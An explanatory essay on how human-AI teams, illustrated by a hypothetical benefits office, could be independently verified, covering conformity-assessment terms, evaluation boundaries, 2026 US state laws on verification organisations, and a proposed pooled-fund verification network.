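# Independent verification of human-AI teams: who could certify them, and can it be done?

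## What a human-AI team is and what it means to verify one

A human-AI team consists of people and an AI system doing one task together, with rules for who decides what. Examples include a doctor who reads scans alongside a detection program and a pilot who shares control with an automated assistant. In independent verification, a separate body (the verifier) tests whether the team meets stated requirements. The verifier must be separate from both the organisation that built the AI (the developer) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer).

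The US state laws of 2026 on outside checks of AI mostly have a narrower aim than verifying human-AI teams. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counts four states that enacted such laws that year. Illinois went furthest, requiring yearly audits from 2028, but its law concerns the catastrophic risks of models and applies to the large companies that develop them, not to the hospitals or benefits offices where people work with them.

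### A benefits office

In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system reads each claim and recommends approval or refusal, and a caseworker accepts or overturns the recommendation. Similar systems exist or are being developed. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a Dutch city whose caseworkers use Avola, a program that applies welfare law as coded rules and leaves the final decision to the caseworker. In the United States, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit Code for America are developing tools to help staff interpret the federal food-benefit rules, according to GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026).

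Suppose the developer runs its model on 1,000 old claims with known answers, and the model gets 950 right. How many wrong decisions will the office make? Nobody can tell from that number. If caseworkers catch 30 of the 50 bad recommendations and wrongly overturn 10 of the 950 good ones, the office makes 30 errors. If they catch 5 and wrongly overturn 45, it makes 90, with exactly the same model. For any yes-or-no decision,

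office accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

where *a* is the share of recommendations that are right, *f* the share of right ones that caseworkers overturn, and *c* the share of wrong ones that they catch. A test of the model alone yields *a* and nothing about the other two. A low *c* is the mark of over-reliance, also known as automation bias: people accept an AI output that they should have rejected.

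Both *f* and *c* depend on how the office runs. In its public register of algorithms, the Dutch city stresses that the caseworker decides. A legal adviser from a civil society group told de Troya and colleagues that the register could not show the conditions under which caseworkers make those decisions. Caseworkers might be short of time, the adviser said, and might have to justify each disagreement with Avola in writing, for quality-assurance staff to check. This was a concern rather than an observation, since none of the study's eight participants was a caseworker. Still, a formal power to overrule Avola does little if caseworkers don't have time to use it.

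Screen design matters too. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending more accurately when an adaptive algorithm controlled how they saw AI-written analysis than when it was presented in either of two other ways. Training staff once is also not enough. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, where use tended to decline and successful adoption required continuing support from the organisation.

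The team gain is the team's performance minus that of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. It can be negative even when the AI helps. In *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), 125 nonprofit caseworkers answered multiple-choice questions on food-benefit rules. Those without help got 49% right, while those who saw suggestions that the researchers had set to be 96 to 100% accurate got about 76%. The suggestions raised scores by about 27 points, but the team gain was about minus 20 points or worse, because anyone who copied every suggestion would have scored at least 96%. These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims, so the figures do not carry over to the invented office, but they do show that a model's score can be very different from its users' score. A leaderboard such as Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which ranks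 models on food-benefit questions, gives only the model's score.

The choice of comparison can also make a tool look better than it is. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI drafting tool at Colorado's unemployment insurance agency. The tool did better than the historical record and staff liked it, but in a randomised trial it did not improve quality or speed compared with unaided staff.

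### Testing, certifying, accrediting

Older industries have established terms for the different kinds of checking, but people debating AI often confuse them. The standard vocabulary is *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that write most technical standards for industry.

Suppose the office has promised that no more than 3% of its refusals will be wrong. *Testing* means determining some characteristic by a set procedure. A tester could slip 500 claims with known answers into the caseworkers' ordinary queues and count the mistaken refusals. A more ambitious test would compare the office with and without the AI. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a trial that did this in child protection. Social workers saw an algorithm's risk scores for some households and not for others, in nearly identical workflows. An *audit* is broader than a test. The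 auditor gathers logs, training records and overturned recommendations, and judges how far they satisfy requirements set before the audit began.

*Verification*, in the strict ISO/IEC sense, means confirming with objective evidence that a claim about the past is true, for instance that caseworkers overturned 6% of recommendations last year. A claim about future use calls for *validation*, which establishes only that the claim is plausible. AI policy uses "verification" more loosely, for any outside finding on whether a system meets requirements, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups evaluating, auditing and verifying together as third-party assessment. The strict distinction still matters because evidence about the office concerns decisions it has already made, while the people who rely on a certificate mostly care about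 future decisions.

This work is only part of what a certificate requires. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes the full process. Someone must state the requirements, gather evidence by test, inspection or audit, and decide whether the evidence is enough before anyone can issue a formal statement that the thing meets the requirements. Further checks, called surveillance, keep the statement current. The statement is a *declaration* if the provider issues it about its own product or service, and a *certification* if an independent body issues it. A certification covers a defined thing, defined requirements and a given time.

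*Accreditation* is a formal finding that a verifier or certifier is competent and impartial. It covers specific tasks, according to Standards Portal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches*, so a laboratory accredited to test software security is not automatically accredited to test caseworkers.

A certificate can be sound and still not cover what matters. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, which a standard covering only the cord cannot show to be electrically safe, because the heating element may be faulty. Similarly, a benchmark of the office's model tests only one part of the team. Certificates for management systems cover an organisation's procedures for handling AI, but an office can follow good procedures and still refuse the wrong people. Readers often mistake these certificates for certificates of the product, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial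 Intelligence Certification* (2024).

ISO/IEC classifies those who do the checking by their relationship to the thing being examined. A first party provides it, a second party has a user's interest in it, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A consultant whom the provider hires and controls still counts as a first party. The same organization can be a different party depending on what it examines. The benefits office is a second party when it tests a model before buying it, because it is the customer, but a first party when it tests its own caseworkers using that model, because it provides the team.

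The standard lists regulators and consumer groups as examples of second parties because they represent users. Under that wording, a body meant to answer to developers, users and regulators together could presumably count as a third party only if it reported to all of them without taking orders from any.

### The evaluation boundary

A finding about the office holds for one version of the software, in one setting, with particular users, tasks and division of authority. These limits are the evaluation boundary. Kalkar and colleagues list six kinds of entry for the verification record that fixes it. For the invented office, the record might look like this:

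| Item in the record | Entry for the benefits office |
|---|---|
| System or service, with its version, components and integrations | Claims assistant, version 4.2, with the office's own rule settings and links to the case-management system and population register |
| Purpose, permitted and excluded uses, operating environment | Recommends approval or refusal of housing-benefit claims; no use in fraud investigations; one city office, about 25 claims per caseworker per day |
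| Users, operators, people affected, division of decision authority | 40 caseworkers with two days' training each; all housing-benefit claimants in the city; the caseworker decides and may overturn any recommendation without a supervisor's consent |
| Inputs, outputs and outside systems that affect results | Claim form, income records, register data up to 30 days old; output is a recommendation with a short written reason |
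| Controls and oversight within the scope of the finding | Weekly review of 50 random decisions; log of overturned recommendations; appeals procedure |
| Exclusions, and the limits they place on the finding | No access to the model's training data; too few claims from self-employed people to support any conclusion about them |

Workload and training also belong in the record, although the paper's list does not name them. If the office moves from 25 claims a day to 40, caseworkers may catch a smaller share of the bad recommendations even though the software has not changed.

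When the developer releases version 4.3, the verifier has to reassess the finding. A neighbouring city that buys version 4.2 cannot reuse the finding, because its workflow, staff and claimants differ. For the same reason, Kalkar and colleagues would not allow general findings about a developer, a model family or a brand. They want verification to continue after launch, because a single check becomes outdated. They would also exempt many uses from verification. For example, if one model both screens job applicants and drafts emails, perhaps only the screening warrants an independent check.

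A record as specific as the one above is of limited use outside the office, and every office would need its own. A certificate with a wider boundary would spread the expense over more offices, but it would cover conditions that nobody had tested.

### The parties, and what makes them a network

The information needed to fill in the record comes from several places. The developer holds what Kalkar and colleagues call upstream information, which covers how it built the system, what data it used, and what errors the system made before release. The deployer, here the office, holds downstream information such as logs, complaints and how often caseworkers overrule the AI. Often nobody has collected this downstream information. De Troya and colleagues report that when the city was asked about error measures during an internal rights assessment of Avola, it answered that errors were too marginal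 to quantify.

A model that Michigan deployed in 2013 to identify fraudulent unemployment claims led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000, according to Magesh and colleagues. The state's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its algorithmic system. Kalkar and colleagues report that the agency impeded state audits by failing to give auditors credible, complete and timely records.

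The office's staff know things that no log records, such as which recommendations they distrust and why. The people affected, here the claimants, know what a wrong refusal did to them and whether the appeal worked, but they are easy to leave out. An ombudsman's researcher who looked at de Troya and colleagues' map of the Dutch system remarked that the link between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it.

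The verifier gathers evidence from all of these people. US laws and bills use the term independent verification organization (IVO) for a verifier that a government licenses or designates. A designation body decides who may act as an IVO, reviews each IVO's work and can remove an IVO from the role. A standards body writes the requirements and the accepted methods. The regulator decides what legal consequences a finding has for the office or the developer, and an insurer can use the finding to price coverage for wrongful refusals.

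Such a set of bodies is a network if its members divide the roles, share evidence and can check one another. For the benefits office, the developer would give its error data to the verifier, the designation body would re-examine a sample of the verifier's work, and the office could appeal a finding to someone other than the verifier who made it. Kalkar and colleagues want no institution to both make and check the rules it applies, but many of the bodies they describe do not exist yet. In 2024 the Schwartz Reisman Institute working group found no well-developed scheme for AI that showed who was responsible for what, or whom an auditor should approach to confirm a given claim.

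There are five competing positions on how to fill these roles. Some people would have governments license private verifiers and let them compete. Kalkar and colleagues would split rule-making, checking and payment among separate bodies, and pay verifiers from a pooled fund that companies must contribute to and a third party distributes. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to having evaluators work inside the companies they evaluate. A more traditional camp relies on public regulators and accredited certifiers. Sceptics of certificates would rather insure the risk, or wait until there are standards worth certifying against. The disagreement is over five questions: whether anyone can measure a human-AI team well enough to certify it, who should choose and pay the verifier, what the verifier may see and publish, what users add to the work of experts, and whether enough competent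 verifiers exist.

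## Licensed private verifiers competing for the work

The proposal to license private verifiers and let them compete goes back to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they argued that governments should make companies buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. Officials would decide what results the public wants, and the regulators would compete to find the best ways to achieve them. In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version, which he called private governance, for the most advanced models. A developer that opted in would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of the model.

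Fathom, a philanthropically funded nonprofit that takes no corporate donations, has brought the idea to US legislatures. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets outcome-based safety standards, licensed expert organisations compete to verify that AI systems meet them, and AI companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and some legal clarity. Fathom sponsored California's Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), which at first closely followed this model but changed substantially before becoming law.

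### The case for a market

Supporters of the market doubt that a government can keep the tests up to date. In a letter included in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a group of academics and civil society experts told legislators that AI is hard for a traditional agency to regulate because nobody can forecast what it will be able to do or when. Developers have the expertise, but Fathom says nobody should trust them to assess themselves. A licensed verifier would ideally have that expertise and be independent of the developers.

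Competition would then improve the methods. Suppose the government decides that no more than 3% of a benefits office's refusals may be wrong, and lets verifiers choose how to check this. One verifier might slip test claims into the caseworkers' queues. Another might recheck a random sample of old refusals. If the second method is equally reliable and half the price, offices will switch to it and other verifiers will copy it. If the regulator's rules had required the first method, the regulator would have to amend them before offices could switch.

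An outcome standard also suits a human-AI team. A limit on wrongful refusals applies to the office's decisions, whether a mistake began with the software or a caseworker, and no official has to prescribe how the two divide the work.

This depends on whether the government can tell a good verifier from a lax one. Companies have reasons to prefer an easy test, so the government has to remove verifiers whose approval turns out to mean little. The rarer the harm, the longer that could take. Imagine a lax verifier that approves ten systems, each with an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one during a three-year licence is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so the verifier would probably apply for renewal with no catastrophe on its record.

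Wrongful refusals are much easier to catch. If the office promised a rate of 3% and the true rate is 6%, an inspector who rechecks 500 refusals will find about 30 wrong ones instead of about 15. A market that relies on outcomes therefore looks more promising for benefits offices than for catastrophic risks.

### From licence to revocation

The March 2025 version of SB 813 set out the whole mechanism. It used the name "multistakeholder regulatory organization" for what later versions call an IVO.

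A private body would apply to California's attorney general with a plan for auditing AI models and applications, dealing with particular dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and making developers disclose incidents. The attorney general would assess the plan, the applicant's staff and its independence from the AI industry, and could then designate the applicant for three years. The attorney general could not change the plan. A coalition of opponents, including the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, pointed out that the bill seemed to require at least one designation, even if no applicant was good enough.

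In the theory, the government sets the outcome and the verifier chooses the method, but SB 813 blurred the two. The attorney general would decide whether a plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", while the verifier would develop the measurable standards. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were undefined. Unless the government sets a number, such as 3%, verifiers can compete by choosing softer targets, which is not the kind of competition Hadfield and Clark intended.

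The verifier would then audit the developer's practices before and after release, with help from outside security firms if necessary. If satisfied, it would issue a certificate. The verifier's plan had to state how long a certificate lasted, what it covered and how large an update would require a new one, so the bill contained something like an evaluation boundary. The bill was at first unclear about whether the certificate covered the developer or the product. Amendments in April 2025 applied it to specific models and applications, leaving the people who used them outside the boundary.

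A certificate would bring a legal benefit, but the verifier would have to decertify a model that stopped meeting its requirements. The attorney general could revoke the verifier's designation if its plan was misleading, it systematically ignored the plan, it lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or a model it had certified caused significant harm. The committee's staff doubted that this would work, because the attorney general would learn about a verifier mainly from the verifier's own annual report and self-audit.

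They also recorded Fathom's estimate that only a handful of bodies, including Fathom itself, had the expertise to qualify.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

Under California's negligence law, people and companies must generally pay for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The March 2025 bill would have created an exception for models and applications that held a verifier's certification at the time of the injury. Defendants would have had an *affirmative defence* that defeated claims for personal injury or property damage even if they had been careless, but not if they had committed intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

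The shield was the main reason for companies to opt in and for opponents to fight the bill. The committee's staff imagined a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Deployers would also have a reason not to look for problems, since knowing about them might later count as evidence of intent. This objection is especially strong for human-AI teams, because the shield would have rewarded a deployer for leaving its logs and complaints unread.

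The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the shield was also unnecessary because courts already consider whether a defendant followed good industry standards. A company could still point to its compliance if a verifier's standards were good. The group argued that injured people should not lose their rights because a verifier's standards were poor.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, made concessions in stages. In April 2025 he accepted a *rebuttable presumption* instead. A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, but the injured person could rebut this with contrary evidence. Deployers lost their protection altogether. The bill then stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee, and when it came back in January 2026 it no longer included the presumption, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813*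 (2026) show.

By then the bill centred on a new state commission on AI standards. Under the June 2026 version, the commission would write a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced safety standard for IVOs to apply. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not master health care, finance, transport and every other field in which people use AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). In August legislators removed the commission and both kinds of standard, and gave the remaining work to the state's Government Operations Agency.

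Both houses passed SB 813 on 30 August 2026, by 67 votes to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the governor signed it on 9 September. Some essays from before that month describe it as a failed bill.

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Nobody has to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from the development, modification or use of an AI system, the fact that someone performed an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do. Because the clause covers "use", deployers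 can rely on it as well as developers. Oddly, it refers to whether an audit took place, not whether the system passed.

So California kept the mechanism's provisions for designation and removal but dropped most of the steps between them. The law creates no certificate, sets no outcome for verifiers to test against, and offers little reward for taking part.

### The laws side by side

| Law or bill | Who undergoes the check | Compulsory? | What the verifier checks | Effect in court |
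|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, signed 9 September 2026 | Any developer, deployer or operator that asks | No | An AI system or model, including one in operation | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |
| California AB 1405, signed 9 September 2026 | Organisations that undergo audits for compliance with state law | Auditors must register from 2029; the act does not itself require any audit | Controls, processes or systems that state law requires for an AI system or model | No special effect |
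| Connecticut pilot, July 2027 to June 2030 | Those who seek verification of an AI model | No | AI models | Admissible only in private suits over injury or property damage, and only for risks within the approved scope |
| Illinois SB 315, signed 6 July 2026 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Yes, every year | The company's compliance with the act, including its own safety framework | Reports go to state authorities; no private suits under the act |
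| Virginia study act, 2026 | Nobody yet | No | Models and applications, if the state adopts a scheme | None |
| Great American AI Act, federal discussion draft of June 2026 | Large frontier developers | Yes, twice a year | The company's compliance, and whether its safety framework is adequate | Results can lead to federal enforcement |

Illinois followed California and New York in imposing safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, but only Illinois requires an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The audit report must describe any material deviation from the act's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency may see the full report,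 while the public gets a high-level summary. The attorney general enforces the act, and private parties cannot sue under it (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

All of that evidence concerns a company. An Illinois audit can establish that a developer followed its own safety framework, but that framework could be mediocre. The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft, would also have verifiers judge whether the framework is adequate. It would add the licences that Hadfield and Clark wanted, with a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation issuing them to IVOs. The center would receive the IVOs' results, refer problems to the attorney general, and suspend or revoke the licences of IVOs that broke the rules. Developers would have to give IVOs unredacted materials and access to staff.

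Connecticut's pilot is closest to Fathom's design. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant names the risks it will check, proposes an acceptable level for each, and chooses the metrics and targets. The department then signs an agreement with each verifier that sets the scope and minimum auditing standards. The state has a say, but the verifier makes the first proposal on outcomes as well as methods. Each verifier could therefore define acceptable risk differently. That may be an advantage in a pilot, because the state could compare them, as long as nobody assumes that all the approvals mean the same thing.

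The act gives verification a narrow legal role. Suppose a verified model recommends the wrong drug dose, and the patient is injured and sues the developer. The developer may offer its verification as evidence if the approved scope covered that kind of error. It loses this right if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction that the verifier required. In an enforcement action by the attorney general or a state agency, the verification is inadmissible and creates no presumption or defence.

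Connecticut can also remove a verifier after a verified model causes the type of harm the programme was supposed to prevent, but only if the harm reflects a material deficiency in the verifier's methods. The early SB 813 lacked this condition, which is fairer to verifiers because even a good test will sometimes pass a system that later fails, but which requires someone to prove the deficiency. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only eighteen months after it begins, which is too soon to tell whether verifiers avoided rare harms through good methods or luck.

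Registration under California's Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) is a weaker filter than a licence. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before they sell or conduct an audit that the law covers. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires an auditor to submit its operating procedure, the standards it uses and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods, but not to pass an examination. The duties after registration are more demanding. An auditor may not audit its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous twelve months, held a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Each report must list what the auditor could not assess and any material gaps in its access. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

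That duty to list gaps would be valuable in auditing a human-AI team. If the audit's scope included the caseworkers' overturned recommendations, an auditor who saw the software's error rates but not those recommendations would have to report the gap.

Virginia moved more slowly. According to the summary in LegiList's *HB 797* (2026), the bill would have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs with the help of an advisory board. The legislature ordered a study instead. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) required the commission to examine, among other things, whether measurable metrics of risk exist and what a verification scheme would cost. If the commission favoured a scheme, it also had to consider whether licensing was feasible. Its report was due on 1 November 2026.

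### Will anyone buy?

In Hadfield and Clark's market, verifiers have guaranteed customers because the government compels companies to buy. Ball's and Fathom's versions rely on a reward to attract customers. California's laws now provide neither compulsion nor much of a reward, so an IVO's income depends on what companies will pay for a good reputation. The Judiciary Committee's staff thought that trust among deployers, consumers and government buyers might be enough of an incentive. That seems more likely for a company that sells to hospitals or city governments, which could demand verification, than for one whose customers don't ask for it.

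Legislators could still require audits later. The Assembly committee identified several California bills that had once included such a requirement, among them SB 53, on frontier developers, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, which both became law without it. The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit and to what standard, more than a lack of interest in auditing. If that is right, it makes sense for SB 813 and AB 1405 to build the profession before the law requires anyone to use it.

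The largest developers no longer seem to need a shield as an inducement. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which requires audits, and in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of the most powerful models. Fathom presents such positions as a convergence on independent verification, but they converge on outside checks, not on Fathom's voluntary market. Amodei's proposal also concerns models rather than the offices that use them.

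### Could any of these laws reach the benefits office?

The Illinois act and the federal draft would not cover the office, even if its claims assistant ran on a frontier model, because their audits concern the model's developer.

In Connecticut, the company that makes the assistant could volunteer its model for the pilot. The verifier would have to reassess the model after a material change in its deployment context or intended use, for instance if the office began using it to recommend refusals instead of summarising claims. The law therefore takes the setting into account, but the verifier still approves the model. It would consider the 40 caseworkers, their training and their workload only if it chose to treat them as part of the context. The courtroom benefit would probably be irrelevant, since a wrongly refused claimant has usually lost money rather than suffered an injury or damage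 to property.

Another section of the same Connecticut bill dealt more directly with benefits agencies. Under the April 2026 version, state agencies could not use AI in delivering public assistance unless they followed standards from two state departments, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). An agency acquiring an AI system would also have to complete an impact assessment and post it online at least 60 days before deployment. Unlike the verification pilot, this rule addresses the deployer. But the agency writes the assessment itself, which makes it a first-party check in ISO/IEC terms. The rule also would not cover a city office, which falls outside the definition of a state agency.

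California comes closest, because the agency must consider whether an IVO can assess an AI system or model "in operation" and may consult organisations that deploy AI as well as those that build it. Under the law, a benefits office could hire a designated IVO to test how caseworkers and software perform together. But nothing would ensure that the IVO was competent to do this, because the minimum criteria mention technical expertise and the risks of AI systems but not the measurement of human decisions.

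Making the check compulsory would take another law. AB 1405 covers audits of controls that are necessary for compliance with state law, so the office's weekly review of 50 decisions and its log of overturned recommendations would count only if a statute made them necessary. AB 1018, a bill on automated systems that make or assist consequential decisions, could create such a requirement. Its April 2025 version would have required developers and deployers to submit these systems to third-party audits. In July 2026 the bill was pending on the Senate floor, and the Assembly committee's summary at that time included a requirement that developers hire auditors but no such requirement for deployers.

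Until a law of that kind passes, a Californian benefits office that wants an independent audit will have to arrange and pay for one voluntarily. The office would receive no state-recognised certificate, and a court would treat the audit as ordinary evidence. The office's best reason to hire an IVO would be to find out how many claimants it was wrongly refusing.

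## A network in which no body both makes and checks the rules

A benefits office that hires an auditor under California's law chooses the auditor, negotiates the price and has a large say in which records the auditor sees. A design that Kalkar and colleagues published in November 2026 would take those choices away from the office. One institution would pick and pay the verifier, another would review the verifier's work, and a neutral authority would settle disputes over access. It is the most complete plan so far for a network that could check human-AI teams, though most of it has not been put into practice.

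### Whose decisions should the evidence inform?

Kalkar and colleagues think that US lawmakers have treated two questions as one: whom to evaluate, and whose decisions the results should inform. The laws focus on frontier developers, so the evidence mostly concerns the capabilities and safeguards of models. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress, under which the government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model. The risk would have to be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, so wrongful refusals of housing benefit would not qualify, even if many offices made them.

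Deployers need different evidence because they want to know how a tool will affect their work, staff and customers. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that the deployers Fathom spoke to wanted independent assurance they could cite, but had no reliable way to find it or judge its quality.

Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make findings about services in use, such as the handling of housing-benefit claims in one city. This comes close to certifying a human-AI team. Checks could also take place before a model is released or when a company builds a product on it.

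A defender of the current laws could reply that verifiers are scarce, only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a single failure at one of them might be irreversible. These are decent reasons to start with the developers, but weaker reasons to design the institutions around them, because a profession that had only tested models would have to learn how to test offices later.

### Four principles and nine roles

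The design rests on four principles. The first is that verifiers provide evidence and other bodies decide what to do about it. A verifier might report that 5% of the office's refusals were wrong, but a regulator would decide whether the office must stop using the software, and a court would decide whether a claimant gets compensation.

The second principle is that those who set the rules do not apply them. Executive Order 14409, on frontier models, breaks this principle. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a complaint that the order combines the roles of standards-setter and verifier, which leaves no outside party with the expertise to catch mistakes.

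The third principle is that the verifiers, who apply the rules, do not police themselves, so someone else must review them. The fourth is that those who pay for evaluations do not control them.

Together these principles produce nine roles, besides the developer, the deployer and the regulators, courts and insurers who use the findings.

| Role | Task in the benefits office's case | Does it exist? |
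|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Decide which uses of AI need an independent check, and make companies pay for it | Yes |
| Standards body | Writes the minimum requirements for an evaluation, the accepted methods and the report templates | The bodies exist, but most of the standards do not |
| Validation institution | Studies whether a test method measures what verifiers think it measures | Candidates such as NIST exist, without this mandate |
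| Designation body | Decides who may assess benefits systems, reviews their work and can remove them | California and Connecticut have each named an agency, but neither scheme has started |
| Certifier of evaluators | Examines the individual people on the verifier's team | No |
| Fund administrator | Collects fees from companies, then selects and pays the verifier | No |
| Verifier | Tests the office and reports the findings | Evaluation firms exist, but the state schemes have yet to designate any |
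| Arbitration authority | Makes binding rulings on disputes over access | No |
| Review panel | Gives a second opinion on a disputed finding | No, because its members must be designated verifiers |

The validation institution's job is easily confused with the certifier's. It checks whether a test method works, while the certifier checks whether a verifier's staff can carry it out. Suppose a verifier adds fake claims to caseworkers' queues to test an office. A certifier can establish that the staff know how to run the test. But if caseworkers can spot the fake claims and take more care over them, even a perfectly run test will make the office look better than it is. Only a study of the method would reveal that. Kalkar and colleagues borrow the distinction from forensic science, where reviewers have had to ask both whether a technique works and whether the examiner applied it properly. They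 want verifiers to say when no validated method exists for a question.

A designation, like an accreditation, would cover only particular kinds of work. The designation body would re-examine a random sample of evaluations, along with high-consequence ones and any that drew credible complaints. It would then accept the work, accept it with corrections or declare it materially deficient. A verifier whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failures would stop receiving new assignments.

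### The pooled fund

The money would come from a compulsory fee that companies pay in advance. Frontier companies would pay first, on a sliding scale based on the expected workload, and deployers would join as the market grows. Neither companies nor verifiers would help govern the fund administrator, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees. An earlier plan, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, also has the fund choose and pay the assessors, but it would accept philanthropic donations and have the nonprofit administrator seek input from industry.

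Kalkar and colleagues divide the fund into five accounts. One pays for ordinary evaluations. A protected reserve pays for replication, retesting and responses to incidents, and neither the funders nor the original verifier can veto its use. A third account funds shared methods, training and new entrants. The other two cover public reporting and the cost of running the system. The reserve seems the most important of the five, because without it every recheck of a doubtful finding would compete with new evaluations for money.

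The fee has good precedents. US public companies must fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees their auditors, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their medicines. But neither precedent includes the most unusual part of the design, in which an outsider assigns a private verifier to a company and pays for the work from a shared fund. The PCAOB fee pays for supervising auditors, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

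That arrangement is rare elsewhere too. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 existing audit schemes, including those for organic food labelling, children's toys and nursing homes. Ten were third-party schemes. In six of these, the audited organisation selected and paid private auditors. In the other four, the regulator selected and paid public inspectors. No scheme in the comparison combined private auditors with selection and payment by someone other than the audited organisation. The closest ongoing precedent that Kalkar and colleagues offer is in Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority can appoint a private expert to review a financial firm at the firm's expense. But it does this case by case, and the firm sometimes appoints the expert itself. A randomised trial of environmental audits also tested paying auditors from a common pot, with encouraging results.

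Kalkar and colleagues want to avoid burdening taxpayers, which works if the companies that build AI pay, but less well for a public benefits office. If the city has to contribute as a deployer, taxpayers will pay. If developers pay for the office's evaluation, they will probably recover some of the cost through the price of the software.

### The benefits office under evaluation

Legislators first set the criteria for which uses need a check. Kalkar and colleagues suggest considering how severe and reversible the harm could be, how sensitive the data are, how autonomous the system is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, whether people can contest the decision, and whether existing oversight can already assess the system. The housing-benefit assistant would probably need a check, because it draws on income records and a tenant wrongly refused could lose their home. The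 appeals procedure makes a check less necessary, and so would a city audit office that could already test the system.

If the use qualifies, the fund administrator invites bids. Each bid is a *pre-evaluation plan* that states the question, the software version, the intended use, the people affected, the methods and the evidence needed. Here the question might be whether no more than 3% of refusals are wrong. One bidder offers a low price to run 1,000 old claims through the model. Another proposes to recheck 500 refusals, place test claims in the queues and interview caseworkers. An allocation committee decides which plans are technically adequate, then compares prices only among those. It rejects the cheaper bid as inadequate because that plan would test the model without the caseworkers.

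The office can object that the winning verifier has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it cannot pick a replacement. The plan then goes on record before testing begins, and the verifier must document and justify any later change, so it cannot quietly move the pass mark to 6% after seeing the results.

Next, the verifier asks the developer for upstream information and the office for downstream information. The designation body checks that these requests are proportionate and that the verifier can keep the material secure. For sensitive items, the developer can insist on a controlled environment that limits copying.

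The developer might refuse to show its training data and offer error rates for each type of claim instead. If the verifier considers that inadequate, the arbitration authority decides, and its decision binds both sides. The European Union's Digital Services Act similarly lets online platforms propose alternative data when researchers request access. This procedure helps the office only if the law also obliges developers to share information with the verifiers of systems that other organisations deploy, because the office never had the design documents.

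The verifier finds 25 wrong refusals among the 500, or 5%. It also notices that nine of the 25 involve people who had recently moved house. The report must distinguish these two results. The 5% answers the question in the plan. The verifier found the pattern among recent movers while exploring the data, and anyone who looks through enough subgroups will find a pattern by chance, so this one is a reason to run another test.

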